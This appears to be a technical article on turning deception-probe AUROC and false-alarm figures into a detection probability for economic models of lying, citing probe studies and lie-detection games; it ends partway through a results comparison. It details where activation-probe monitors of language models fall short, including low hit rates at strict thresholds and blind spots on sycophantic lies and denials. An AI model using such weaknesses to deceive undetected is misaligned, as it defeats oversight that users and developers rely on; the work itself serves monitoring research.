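# Translating probe AUROC and false-positive rates into a detection-probability parameter

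## The detection rate in economic models and the scores reported for probes

Economists often model lying as a game in which a sender knows some fact and makes a statement about it to a receiver, who does not know the fact and acts on the statement. The two want different things, so the sender may gain by lying. In some of these games, the receiver has a lie detector that catches each lie with the same fixed probability, and the economist works out how both players behave as that probability rises.

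Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can also produce statements that contradict the information they hold. Researchers have built detectors for such statements, including probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) and output a score for deception. We should be able to use the games to work out whether a given probe is accurate enough to make honesty the better choice. But a game has a single detection probability, q, while papers on probes report how well the scores separate lies from honest statements, or what share of lies the probe catches at a stated rate of false alarms. Neither figure can be used directly as q.

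### A sender, a receiver and a detector

*Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection* (Min and Ederer, 2025) uses close to the simplest version of the game. The world is in state 0 or 1, and both players know how likely each is. The sender sees the state and sends the message 0 or 1. A message that differs from the state is a lie. The detector flags a lie with probability q and never flags a true message. The receiver sees the message and any flag, then chooses action 0 or 1. He wants his action to match the state, while the sender always wants action 1. The paper's example is a politician who always wants a war and voters who want one only when it is justified.

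Both players know q. There is no fine for getting caught, so a flag hurts the sender only by changing what the receiver believes. True statements are never flagged, so a receiver who sees a flag knows for certain that the statement is false. If there are only two possible states, he then also knows the true one, but with three or more he has only ruled out the one the sender claimed. Min and Ederer consider false alarms in an extension.

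An equilibrium is a pair of plans, one for each player, such that neither gains by changing plan while the other keeps to theirs. In the version that Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, uses, the receiver's beliefs must also follow from the sender's plan by Bayes's rule wherever the rule applies. In a fully truthful equilibrium every sender reports the truth, whatever the state, and none gains by lying. To test for one, suppose that the receiver believes every unflagged statement, and compare the sender's payoff from the truth with the gamble of a lie:

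U(truth) ≥ q × U(flagged lie) + (1 − q) × U(believed lie)

Suppose a seller earns 4 from an honest description, 10 from a lie the buyer believes and nothing from a flagged lie. If lies are flagged with probability q, lying earns 10 × (1 − q) on average, which is more than 4 when q is below 0.6. Real models are harder because the payoff from a flagged lie isn't given and depends on how the receiver reacts to the flag. When everyone tells the truth in equilibrium, no flag goes up, so the model has to specify a reaction to an event that never happens.

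The players' interests matter as much as q. In Min and Ederer's model, the sender and receiver have no common interest, and there is no fully revealing equilibrium. The sender commits in advance to a rule for choosing messages, and lies more when detection improves modestly. In *Lies and consequences* (Balbuzanov, 2019), the players' interests are partly aligned and the sender makes no such commitment. Full revelation is then possible, even at some detection probabilities below one half.

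### From activations to a flag

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a long list of numbers for each token at each layer. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), researchers first used probes to find out which information a simple formula could read from those numbers, and later adapted probes into safety monitors.

Training a probe takes labelled examples. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, built a dataset called DolusChat, with about 65,000 conversations that each come with one truthful and one deceptive answer, and set aside 5% of it to train their detector. For each answer they took the activations at the model's middle layer, at the last token, and fitted a logistic regression. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, write the formula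 for this kind of probe as

P(lie | h) = σ(w·h + b)

where h is the list of activations, w a list of learned weights, b a learned constant and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Running a probe costs very little, since the model has already computed h in order to answer; *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) relies on this to screen conversations cheaply.

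An answer has many tokens, which must be reduced to one score. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, try the mean over tokens, the maximum, the last token and a weighted sum. With any of these methods, the probe scores a whole answer, which may contain several claims or none.

A score counts as a flag when it exceeds a threshold. Moustafa and colleagues use a default threshold of 0.5 when counting the lies a probe catches. Cundy and Gleave instead adjust the threshold until the detector reaches a chosen error rate.

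### Hit rate, false-alarm rate and AUROC

Suppose a researcher runs a probe on 100 lies and 1,000 honest statements, and tries three thresholds. The numbers are invented.

| Threshold | Lies flagged (of 100) | Honest statements flagged (of 1,000) | Hit rate β | False-alarm rate α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.002 |
| 0.7 | 70 | 10 | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 90 | 100 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

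The hit rate, β, also called recall or the true-positive rate, is the share of lies that the probe flags. The false-alarm rate, α, also called the false-positive rate, is the share of honest statements that it flags. Each threshold produces one pair of β and α, called an operating point. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots β against α for every possible threshold.

The AUROC is the area under that curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores above a randomly chosen honest statement, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Joining the three points and the two corners of the plot with straight lines gives an area of about 0.93. This means the lie has the higher score in roughly 93,000 of the 100,000 possible pairs of a lie and an honest statement.

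About 92% of that area lies to the right of α = 0.10, where the probe flags more than one honest statement in ten and few people would use it. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) argue that a detector of jailbreaks (prompts written to get a model past its safety training) can have a high AUROC, which measures how well it ranks cases, and still miss most attacks of a given kind at a strict threshold. The same thing happens with deception. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents under pressure to deceive, a probe for falsification reached an AUROC of 0.979 but caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs with the threshold set for 2% false alarms and only 18.9% at 1%.

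A probe has no detection rate until someone picks a threshold. Cundy and Gleave's detector had a detection rate of about 35% with the false-positive rate set to zero, and 99.8% with it set to 25%. In the basic economic models, the detector has no false positives (α = 0) and a detection rate of q (β = q), which puts it on the left edge of the ROC plot, so the 35% figure is the one that corresponds to q.

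### Two meanings of calibration

Papers on detectors use the word "calibration" for two different jobs, and a probe can do well at one and badly at the other.

One use of calibration is to set the threshold from honest data alone, which helps because honest examples are plentiful and confirmed lies are scarce. Tehabsim and colleagues score a set of benign prompts and put the threshold at the 1 − α quantile of those scores. With 1,000 honest statements and a target false-positive rate of 1%, ten statements score above the threshold. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (2026) extends the idea to every threshold by converting each raw score into the false-positive rate that a threshold at that score would produce. This calibration fixes α for data that resemble the calibration set, but β still has to be measured on actual lies.

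The other job is to make scores match observed frequencies, so that 80% of statements scored 0.8 are lies. Platt scaling and temperature scaling, two standard methods that *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) reviews, refit the scores on labelled examples held out from training. Researchers often measure the result by the expected calibration error, the average gap between score and frequency. This error can be much larger on new data. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) reports that a probe for judging whether a video model has enough evidence to answer had errors between 0.10 and 0.14 on familiar data and 0.81 on an outside benchmark.

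A probe can be well calibrated in the frequency sense and still have a poor operating point. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds behind every score by the same constant, so no score crosses 0.5, and a probe with its threshold there still flags the same statements. Any rescaling that keeps the scores in order leaves the ROC curve unchanged. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports a detector that had a higher AUROC on one benchmark than on another (0.997 against 0.991) and a higher hit rate at 1% false alarms (97.2% against 95.8%), but more than twice the calibration error (0.083 against 0.034).

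The threshold matters for q because the game depends on how often a flag is raised. Whether scores match observed frequencies matters to a receiver who wants to read a score as a probability, and that match also depends on how common lies are. A score that is accurate on a test set where half the statements are lies will overstate the risk in the table's mix, where one statement in eleven is a lie. The hit rate and the false-alarm rate do not depend on the mix, as long as the kinds of lies and honest statements stay the same.

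### What counts as a lie

Even a perfectly measured β may be the hit rate for something other than lying as the model defines it. In Min and Ederer's game, messages have fixed literal meanings, and a lie is a message that differs from the true state. Sobel similarly defines a lie as a message whose accepted meaning excludes what the sender believes to be the truth, regardless of intent. He reserves "deception" for leading the receiver to beliefs further from the truth than another available message would have, and notes that either can occur without the other.

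These games can use such a simple definition because the sender sees the state, so any false statement she makes is knowingly false. Language models make mistakes, and the people who label data for probes have to decide how to handle those mistakes.

Some datasets label statements only as true or false. A probe trained on them may learn to detect falsehood, so it would be correct to fire on an honest error, which has no counterpart in the game. Other datasets compare the statement with the model's belief. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) pressure a model to say something false about a fact, then ask it about the same fact several times in neutral terms. They count a lie when the answer under pressure conflicts with the neutral answers. If the neutral answers disagree with each other, they record no belief and no lie. Their definition also requires an intent to make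 the receiver accept the statement, but they build that intent into the scenarios and do not check for it. Tyagi and Heimersheim add a further restriction, keeping only the cases where the model knows the correct answer.

Cundy and Gleave call an answer deceptive if earlier text in the conversation directly contradicts it, which avoids the question of what the model believes. This definition is probably the closest match to the game, since the true state is given in the conversation, where the model can read it. The match is not exact, because Moustafa and colleagues divide DolusChat roughly evenly into fabrications, exaggerations and omissions, and an omission can be literally true. Sobel classes such a statement as true but not the whole truth, and the detector in Min and Ederer's game would never flag it.

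The most demanding target is intent. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) focus on detecting strategic deception, a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. They argue that researchers lack examples they can label with confidence. In one MASK scenario, the model plays a guard who must tell the President whether secret documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were, writing in the style of a novel, with stage directions. MASK would score this as a lie, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model thought the scene was real. They also told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model. It was so hard to talk out of this claim that they think the prompt had changed its belief, in which case Gemini believed its false statement. Doubtful labels like these can make a measured β or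 α too high or too low.

The choice of definition also changes the scores. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth worked on the others but did poorly on sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear, and on cases that separate the true answer from the one the user expects. Moustafa and colleagues' logistic probe had an AUROC of 0.84 on models told to convince a user of something false about themselves. Its AUROC was 0.13, far worse than guessing, on models that denied knowing how to do something hazardous, because it mostly gave the lies lower scores than the honest answers.

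### The steps of the conversion

Getting from a published probe result to a number that one can set beside an economic model takes six steps.

1. State the game. Write down what the sender gains from a believed lie, what the receiver does after a flag and how far their interests overlap, because these settle what detection probability truthful reporting requires, if any will do.
2. Find the operating point. Take the hit rate at a stated false-alarm rate. If a paper gives only the AUROC, getting a hit rate out of it requires an assumption about the shape of the ROC curve.
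3. Check that point on honest data from the setting where the probe will run. A threshold that gives 1% false alarms on tidy test prompts may give far more on real conversations.
4. Fix what counts as one lie, both the definition and the unit. *AgentDecept* sets its false-alarm rate per neutral turn but counts hits per trajectory, a whole run of an agent at a task, whereas the sender in the basic game sends one message.
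5. Combine the two error rates. The basic models assume α = 0, and once honest statements can trigger the flag too, it tells the receiver less and honesty no longer protects the sender from suspicion.
6. Compare the result with the probability that the game requires, for the same kind of lie.

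## Detection rates the models require for truthful reporting

The seller in the earlier example needed a detection probability of at least 0.6 for honesty to be the better choice, a figure calculated from three invented payoffs. Economic models of lying differ mostly in what determines the payoff of a caught lie, and the detection rates they require vary widely. One model allows fully truthful reporting with a detector that catches about 4% of lies, while another requires a perfect detector. In all of these cases, the detector is assumed never to flag a truthful report.

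### Fixed payoffs

Write U for the payoff of an uncaught lie, T for the payoff of the truth and C for the payoff of a caught lie. The earlier condition for honesty then rearranges to

q ≥ (U − T) / (U − C)

For the seller, the minimum detection probability is (10 − 4)/(10 − 0) = 0.6. Equivalently, the odds of detection, q/(1 − q), must be at least (U − T)/(T − C), the gain from a successful lie divided by the loss from a caught one. The seller can gain 6 or lose 4, so the odds must be at least 3 to 2.

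The required q is very sensitive to C. If a court fines the seller 10 for each caught lie, C falls to −10 and q only has to reach 0.3. If the buyer ignores the lie and still pays 3, q has to reach about 0.86. Once the seller earns as much from a caught lie as from the truth, q has to be 1, and even then the seller is indifferent between lying and telling the truth.

The required detection probability q also depends on the state, here the item's quality. A seller with a poorer item might earn only 1 from describing it honestly, so deterring her from lying would require q = 0.9. A seller with a worthless item earns nothing from the truth and nothing from a caught lie, so she loses nothing by lying. For fully truthful reporting, q must be high enough to deter the sender most tempted to lie.

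### A sender who wants slightly more than the truth

In *Lies and consequences*, the state x can be any number from 0 to 1. The receiver wants to take an action equal to x, while the sender wants x + b, where b is her bias. For example, the receiver could be a lawyer deciding how much weight to put on a witness, who may misstate how much she knows. With quadratic loss, the sender's loss is the square of the distance between the action and x + b, so telling the truth gives her a loss of b² in every state.

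Suppose she claims m instead. If the detector misses the lie, the receiver believes her and takes action m. If it catches the lie, he takes some action y. The detector never flags a claim in a fully truthful equilibrium, so Bayes's rule does not restrict what he believes after a flag. For each claim, we can therefore pick the y between 0 and 1 that best deters lying.

Her expected loss from the lie is

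q(x + b − y)² + (1 − q)(x + b − m)²

This is smallest for the sender whose ideal action, x + b, equals the average of the two possible actions, qy + (1 − q)m. Her expected loss is then q(1 − q)(y − m)², so the claim m tempts nobody if

q(1 − q)(y − m)² ≥ b²

After a flag, the receiver should move as far as he can from the claim, to 1 if the claim was low and to 0 if it was high. A claim of exactly 1/2 is the hardest to deter, because he can move only 1/2 away from it. The condition becomes q(1 − q)/4 ≥ b², which holds for q between 1/2 − √(1 − 16b²)/2 and 1/2 + √(1 − 16b²)/2. Since q(1 − q) never exceeds 1/4, no q satisfies the condition when b is above 1/4.

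The upper end can go a little higher. When q is large and the receiver answers a flagged middling claim with 0, the sender most tempted by that claim would need a state below 0, and no such sender exists. He can then answer 0 to every flagged claim from 2b upwards and keep the answer 1 for lower claims. Claims just under 2b become the hardest to deter, and he can move 1 − 2b away from those. For b up to 1/4, the full interval is

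1/2 − √(1 − 16b²)/2 ≤ q ≤ 1/2 + √(1 − 4b²/(1 − 2b)²)/2

A fully truthful equilibrium also exists at q = 1, whatever the bias.

| Bias b | Lowest q | Highest q below 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.042 | 0.984 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.873 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For example, when b = 0.2, √(1 − 0.64) is 0.6, so the lower limit is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. Other convex loss functions give a similar pattern when b is below 1/4, and truthful equilibria exist around q = 1/2 but not close to 0 or just below 1.

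The 4% minimum for b = 0.1 assumes that a single flag would make the receiver move to the far end of the scale, at least half the scale away from the sender's claim. This sender loses only 0.01 by telling the truth, so the threat of such a large move is enough even at a low detection rate. If the receiver never moves more than 0.3 from a flagged claim, the condition becomes q(1 − q) × 0.09 ≥ b². The range for b = 0.1 then shrinks to between about 0.13 and 0.87, and no value of q satisfies the condition for b = 0.2.

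Even if a truthful equilibrium exists, the players may not end up in it. Below q = 1, there are also equilibria in which the sender gives only coarse information and the messages lose their literal meaning. *Lies and consequences* offers two reasons to expect the truthful one. First, if the receiver has quadratic loss or all states are equally likely, the sender does at least as well on average in the truthful equilibrium as in any equilibrium where each message comes from an unbroken range of states. Second, the truthful equilibrium survives when the sender can invent new messages and credibly explain who would send them.

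### Why better detection can break truthfulness

Truthful reporting requires an upper limit on the detection rate because a caught liar gets a predictable action, which some senders will like. This may seem odd, since a better detector should deter liars more.

When b = 0.2, as before, a sender in state 0 wants action 0.2. If the receiver answers flagged low claims with action 0, the sender will lie and claim 0.2, because she gets the action she wants if the detector misses the lie and action 0, the same as for the truth, if it catches it. Something similar holds for every claim between 0 and 0.4, so the receiver can't answer those claims with 0 when they are flagged. He has to act as if the state were 1.

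But a sender in state 0.77 wants action 0.97, so she benefits from this reaction. She claims a state just under 0.4 and hopes to be flagged. At q = 0.95 her expected loss is 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.6², or about 0.017, well below the 0.04 she would lose by telling the truth. At q = 0.85 even the most tempted sender expects to lose about 0.046 from this lie, because the receiver is too likely to believe her. Once detection is reliable enough, then, senders can use the flag to send a message. At q = 1, however, a lie by the sender in state 0 is always detected, so the receiver can safely answer every flag with 0, and senders report truthfully again.

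A detection probability above the upper limit may reduce honesty only slightly. The same game has an equilibrium in which every sender above some cutoff tells the truth and only those below it pool, and the cutoff falls to 0 as q approaches 1. For b = 0.2, a detector with q = 0.95 therefore rules out perfect honesty but doesn't necessarily cause widespread lying.

### Vague statements and outside penalties

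The upper limit disappears if the sender can name a range of states, which counts as a lie only when the true state is outside it. *Lies and consequences* constructs an equilibrium for q of at least 1/2 in which a sender in state x names a range that starts at x and can end below 1. The receiver correctly assumes that the true state is the lowest value in the range.

A sender in a high state can no longer trigger a flag by claiming a low state. In state 0.77, for example, "at least 0.3" is true, so it isn't flagged and she gets action 0.3, which is worse for her than the honest action. Only senders below the start of a range could profit from falsely claiming it. For ranges that start low, the receiver responds to a flag with the top of the range, which is further from what these senders want than the honest action would be. Better detection makes this response more likely, so it always helps.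 With quadratic loss and b below 1/4, full truthfulness is possible at every q at or above the old lower limit, which is 0.042 for b = 0.1 and 0.20 for b = 0.2.

A penalty from outside has the same effect, even with precise messages. If each caught lie costs the sender an extra ε, a truthful equilibrium exists whenever

q ≥ b² / (b² + ε)

The fixed-payoff formula also applies here. The sender loses nothing from the best possible lie if it goes undetected (U = 0), b² from telling the truth (T = −b²), and at least b² + ε from a caught lie, where ε is the penalty. For b = 0.2, the required detection probability is 0.5 with a penalty of 0.04 and 0.1 with a penalty of 0.36. The receiver answers every flag with 0, so without the penalty a sender in state 0 would do no worse by being caught than by telling the truth. The penalty deters this sender too. The formula holds for any bias, including those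 above 1/4. A developer who trains a model against a lie detector can set such a penalty directly, but a user who only sees a flag usually can't.

### Opposed interests and a committed sender

In Min and Ederer's two-state game, the sender always wants action 1 and faces no outside penalty. Let μ be the prior probability of state 1, and t the lowest probability of state 1 at which the receiver takes action 1. In the main case, μ is below t, so the receiver takes action 0 unless he gets further information.

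The fixed-payoff formula shows why honesty fails. In state 0, telling the truth leads to action 0. A caught lie does too, because a flag on the message 1 reveals that the state is 0. The sender's payoff from a caught lie, C, therefore equals her payoff from the truth, T, and she does better by lying at any q below 1. At q = 1, the receiver learns the state from any message, so the sender is indifferent between lying and telling the truth.

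She isn't free to lie as much as she likes, though, because the receiver knows the rule she has committed to. If she lied in every instance of state 0 and nothing caught her, he would ignore her. Suppose she always sends 1 in state 1 and lies in a share λ of the cases in state 0. When the receiver sees an unflagged 1, his belief in state 1 is

μ / (μ + (1 − μ) × λ × (1 − q))

She lies as often as she can without pushing this below t, which gives

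λ = μ(1 − t) / (t(1 − μ)(1 − q))

Detection removes a share q of her lies, and she makes up for it by lying 1/(1 − q) times as often, so exactly as many lies get through as before. This works until λ reaches 1 and she is lying in every case of state 0, at

q = (t − μ) / (t(1 − μ))

Up to this threshold the detector changes neither player's payoff. Above it, the receiver gains and the sender loses.

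With μ = 1/3 and t = 1/2, the threshold is 0.5. The table covers 600 cases, 200 in state 1 and 400 in state 0.

| q | Lies in state 0 | Lies in state 0 that get through | Lies in state 1 | Correct actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 200 | 0 | 400 |
| 0.25 | 267 | 200 | 0 | 400 |
| 0.5 | 400 | 200 | 0 | 400 |
| 0.8 | 375 | 75 | 125 | 500 |
| 0.95 | 391 | 20 | 180 | 571 |

A receiver who ignored the sender and always took action 0 would also be right 400 times, so a detector that catches half of all lies does not help him.

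Above the threshold, the sender starts to lie in state 1 as well, even though the truth would seem to serve her there. If the detector catches her claiming 0 in state 1, the receiver learns that the state is 1 and takes action 1, as she wants. Because the detector misses some of these lies, an unflagged 0 no longer proves that the state is 0. She mixes her messages so that the receiver is willing to take action 1 after any unflagged message, and in state 0 she can now get action 1 by telling the truth. At q = 0.8, the receiver acts correctly more often than he did with no detector, even though 500 of the 600 statements are false, up from 200.

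When state 1 is rarer, the receiver needs a better detector. With μ = 0.1 and t = 1/2, the threshold is 0.4/0.45, or about 0.889. Without detection, this sender can get away with lying in only one in nine cases of state 0, so she could lie up to nine times as often before she was lying in all of them. The detector has to catch eight in nine lies just to cancel that increase.

The formula is different when the receiver already leans towards the sender's preferred action, which may be common with chatbots because users often believe them by default. When μ is above t, the threshold detection probability is (μ − t)/(μ(1 − t)), which is again 0.5 for μ = 2/3 and t = 1/2. Below that threshold, the sender can send the message 0 in both states and the receiver takes action 1 every time.

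A language model with fixed weights and a known record of lying comes closer to satisfying the commitment assumption than most human speakers, who can change their minds, although that record may not have been chosen to persuade anyone. With more than two actions, the baseline's flat stretch below the threshold remains only if the receiver's prior belief is low enough or high enough. Rare false alarms do not remove it.

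### More than two states

Min and Ederer find that with three or more states, detection changes neither player's payoff at any q, including q = 1. This holds even though they assume that a sender who is indifferent between several rules uses the one that is best for the receiver.

The proof works because a flag now rules out only the state the sender claimed. Suppose the states are low, middle and high, and the receiver takes action 1 only if the state is probably high. The sender commits to this rule: in the high state she says "low", in the low state she says "high", and in the middle state she says "low" as often as she can while leaving him willing to act, and "high" otherwise. All these statements are false, so the detector flags each with the same probability and the flag carries no information. The receiver knows the rule, so he reads "low" as a recommendation to act and learns exactly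 what he would have learned without a detector.

This result depends on the receiver having learned to read the messages as a code. Someone who takes "low" to mean low wouldn't take the action the sender wants. The result shows that a high hit rate can't guarantee any benefit when sender and receiver share a code, but it is less relevant to statements that people take at face value.

Vague messages also make detection useless here, even with two states. The sender says "the state is 0 or 1" always in state 1 and in a limited share of cases in state 0. This statement is never false, so there is no lie to detect, and the sender's commitment makes it just credible enough for the receiver to act on. In *Lies and consequences*, vagueness helped because the receiver read each range at its lowest value.

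### When the commitment binds only some of the time

Min and Ederer also consider a sender whose commitment binds only with some probability and who can otherwise say anything. If it binds one time in three, still with μ = 1/3 and t = 1/2, the receiver acts correctly in 67% of cases without a detector. This share climbs to 75% as q rises towards 0.25, drops back to 67% at q = 0.25, stays there until q = 0.5, and then rises towards 100%.

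When the detection probability q is below 0.25, the receiver trusts the sender too little to act on an unflagged 1. The sender's best plan is to claim 0 in state 1 and hope the detector flags the lie, which would give the receiver useful information. Once q reaches 0.25, an unflagged 1 is believable enough for ordinary persuasion to work, so the sender goes back to lying in state 0. Raising q from 0.24 to 0.30 therefore makes the receiver worse off. Above 0.5, the sender always claims 1, and the receiver learns only from the flags.

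### Opposed interests without commitment

Dziuda and Salas (2018), in *Communication with Detectable Deceit*, study a sender who always wants a higher action and makes no commitment. The detector again catches each lie with a fixed probability. Sadakane and Tam (2022), in *Cheap talk and Lie detection*, describe the equilibrium using two cutoffs, here called *a* and *h*. The sender lies when the state is below *a*, claiming that it is above *h*, and otherwise tells the truth. The receiver identifies states between *a* and *h* exactly. After an unflagged claim above *h*, he can't tell an honest sender from an undetected liar, and he acts as if the state were *h*.

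The receiver infers from a flag that the state is below a. Senders in the middle therefore stay honest, because a sender slightly above a would risk being taken for one of the worst if she lied. A sender near 0 has little to lose from a flag, so she lies at every q below 1.

A simple case shows how much lying remains. Let all states be equally likely, let the receiver's action be the state he expects, and let the sender's payoff be that action. Liars are spread evenly between 0 and a, so a caught liar gets a/2. A sender exactly at a must be indifferent between the truth and a lie:

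a = q × a/2 + (1 − q) × h

Unflagged claims above h come from honest senders between h and 1 and from liars the detector missed. For the average state among them to equal h, as the receiver's action requires, h has to be 1 − a. Putting this into the equation gives

a = 2(1 − q) / (4 − 3q)

The sender lies in 50% of states when the detection probability q is 0, 40% at q = 0.5, 25% at q = 0.8 and 15% at q = 0.9. Reducing lies to 10% requires a q of about 0.94, and 5% requires 0.97. There is no threshold at which the sender abruptly switches to honesty, so whoever uses this model has to decide how much lying is acceptable and read off the corresponding q.

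In Dziuda and Salas's game, the players' interests are just as opposed as in Min and Ederer's, yet detection reduces lying at every level. Their sender, unlike Min and Ederer's, can't commit to a rate of lying that keeps her believable, and their game adds intermediate states in which a caught lie leaves her worse off than the truth would. The result depends on two assumptions about what the receiver believes after unexpected messages, because games without commitment have many equilibria and Dziuda and Salas need these assumptions to single this one out.

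### Inspection at a cost

In all these games the detector runs on every statement at no cost, which is close to how a probe works. Sadakane and Tam instead let the receiver decide, after hearing a claim, whether to pay a cost c to find out if it is true. Inspection is always accurate, so the detection probability is how often the receiver inspects.

In one of their examples all states between 0 and 1 are equally likely and c is 25/288, or about 0.087. Senders above 1/2 truthfully say so, senders below 1/4 make the same claim falsely, and those in between truthfully report the middle range. The receiver takes action 13/24 after an uninspected high claim, 3/8 after the middle claim and 1/8 after a lie he has caught. If the sender's payoff equals the action, he has to inspect high claims with probability

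(13/24 − 3/8) / (13/24 − 1/8) = 0.4

This is (U − T)/(U − C) once more, except that he inspects exactly this often and leaves the liars indifferent.

The receiver can't do better by inspecting enough to stop all lying. An inspection is worth w(1 − w)d² to him, where w is the share of liars among those who make the claim and d is the distance between the average honest state and the average lying state. If nobody lied, w would be 0 and he would stop inspecting, so everyone would lie again. Equilibria with inspection exist only if c, the cost of an inspection, is below 1/4 and the average state is below 1/2 + √(1/4 − c). The average state has a limit because a receiver who expects a high state has too few liars to find. When states are equally likely, the share of liars in the receiver's best equilibrium is below 10% for any c and falls towards zero as c falls.

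Sadakane and Tam also compare lie detection with an inspection that reveals the state itself at the same cost. The receiver does worse with state inspection whenever he would use it. He treats a caught liar as what she is, which raises C back to T and removes the deterrent. With lie detection, he learns only that the claim was false, so a middling sender who lies risks being mistaken for a bad one.

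### The requirements side by side

All figures assume an error-free flag.

| Model | Requirement | What meeting it buys |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed payoffs | q ≥ (U − T)/(U − C), with C below T | The truth pays in each state where this holds |
| *Lies and consequences*, precise messages | 0.042 to 0.984 for b = 0.1; 0.20 to 0.873 for b = 0.2; 0.5 for b = 0.25; or q = 1 | A fully truthful equilibrium exists, alongside others |
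| The same game with vague messages | At least 0.042 for b = 0.1; at least 0.20 for b = 0.2 | The same, with no upper limit |
| The same game with a penalty ε and precise messages | q ≥ b²/(b² + ε) is enough | The same, for any bias |
| Min and Ederer, two states | Above (t − μ)/(t(1 − μ)): 0.5 for μ = 1/3 and 0.889 for μ = 0.1, with t = 1/2 | Better decisions by the receiver, but no truthful reporting |
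| Min and Ederer, three or more states | None | No change in either player's payoff at any q |
| Dziuda and Salas | No q below 1 for full truthfulness; about 0.94 for lies in 10% of states in the simple case | Honesty from all but the lowest states |
| Sadakane and Tam | c below 1/4 and an average state below 1/2 + √(1/4 − c); the receiver chooses how often to inspect | Partial honesty, with some lying left to make inspection worthwhile |

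## From AUROC to a hit rate at a chosen false-alarm rate

Many papers on probes report an AUROC but not the hit rate at a low false-alarm rate, which is the figure closest to q. The AUROC is the average hit rate over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 1. False-alarm rates below 1% make up a hundredth of that range, so catching every lie at those strict thresholds, rather than none, adds at most 0.01 to a probe's AUROC.

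Two invented probes, both with an AUROC of 0.95, show how much hit rates can differ at the same false-alarm rate. Probe A scores 90% of lies above every honest statement, and the other 10% have the same score distribution as honest statements. Its AUROC is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, and it catches 90.1% of lies at a 1% false-alarm rate. Probe B scores every lie above 95% of honest statements and below the remaining 5%, so it catches no lies until the false-alarm rate reaches 5%.

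The two measures can also move in opposite directions on real data. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained probes to detect spam emails from ten or fewer examples of spam, then tested them on text messages. Adding many ordinary emails to the training data raised the average AUROC of their five best probes by 0.012 but lowered the hit rate at 1% false alarms by about 3 percentage points. According to *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?* (2023), the hit rate at a fixed false-alarm rate is popular with anti-virus companies.

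### The conversion for normal scores

To model the ROC curve, we make the usual assumption that the scores of honest statements and of lies are normally distributed with the same spread. We can set the mean to 0 for honest statements and d for lies, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

The difference between a random lie's score and a random honest statement's score is then normal with mean d and variance 2. It is above zero with probability Φ(d/√2), which is the AUROC, so

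d = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC)

*Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023) uses the same formula to simulate scores with a chosen AUROC. For a false-alarm rate of α, the threshold goes at z = Φ⁻¹(1 − α), and the share of lies above it is

β = Φ(d − z)

For an AUROC of 0.95, Φ⁻¹(0.95) is 1.645 and d is 2.326. The threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate is also 2.326, so the average lie scores at the threshold and the probe catches half of all lies.

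| AUROC | β at α = 0.1% | β at α = 1% | β at α = 5% | β at α = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10% | 30% | 57% | 70% |
| 0.95 | 22% | 50% | 75% | 85% |
| 0.99 | 58% | 83% | 95% | 98% |
| 0.999 | 90% | 98% | 99.7% | 99.9% |

Raising AUROC from 0.95 to 0.99 cuts the share of missed lies at a 1% false-alarm rate from a half to a sixth. Under the assumption of normal scores, the hit rate also falls towards zero as α does, because normal scores have no upper limit and some honest statements will exceed any threshold. A flag with no false alarms, as in the basic economic models, would then catch no lies, whatever the AUROC.

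### When lies and honest statements differ in spread

Lies may vary more in score than honest statements do, or less. Let s be the standard deviation of the lies' scores divided by that of the honest scores. Gneiting and Vogel (2018), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves*, give the curve and its area for this case, which in the notation used here become

m = √(1 + s²) × Φ⁻¹(AUROC) and β = Φ((m − z)/s)

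where m is the mean score of the lies. The hit rates at 1% false alarms change a great deal:

| AUROC | Lies half as spread out (s = 0.5) | Equal spread (s = 1) | Lies twice as spread out (s = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 4% | 30% | 61% |
| 0.95 | 16% | 50% | 75% |
| 0.99 | 71% | 83% | 92% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 98% | 99% |

When honest scores are more spread out than lie scores, a few of them are far higher than the typical lie's score, and a strict threshold has to be above nearly all of those. In the 4% case, any threshold with a false-alarm rate below about 0.2% does worse than flagging statements at random. The spread stops mattering much only at an AUROC of 0.999.

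### The formula against measured hit rates

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, report both the AUROC and the hit rate at 1% false alarms on the same examples, so their results can be used to test the formula. They trained five kinds of probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, for each of three targets: deception, sycophancy and high-stakes conversations. The probes differ in how they combine tokens and in whether they use logistic regression or the difference between the average activations of the two classes. The table compares some of their results with the equal-spread prediction.

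| Target and probe | AUROC | Predicted β at α = 1% | Measured β |
|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes, difference of averages, mean over tokens | 0.962 | 57% | 40% |
| High stakes, logistic, last token | 0.968 | 62% | 68% |
| Sycophancy, logistic, mean over tokens | 0.970 | 63% | 79% |
| Sycophancy, difference of averages, last token | 0.976 | 68% | 86% |
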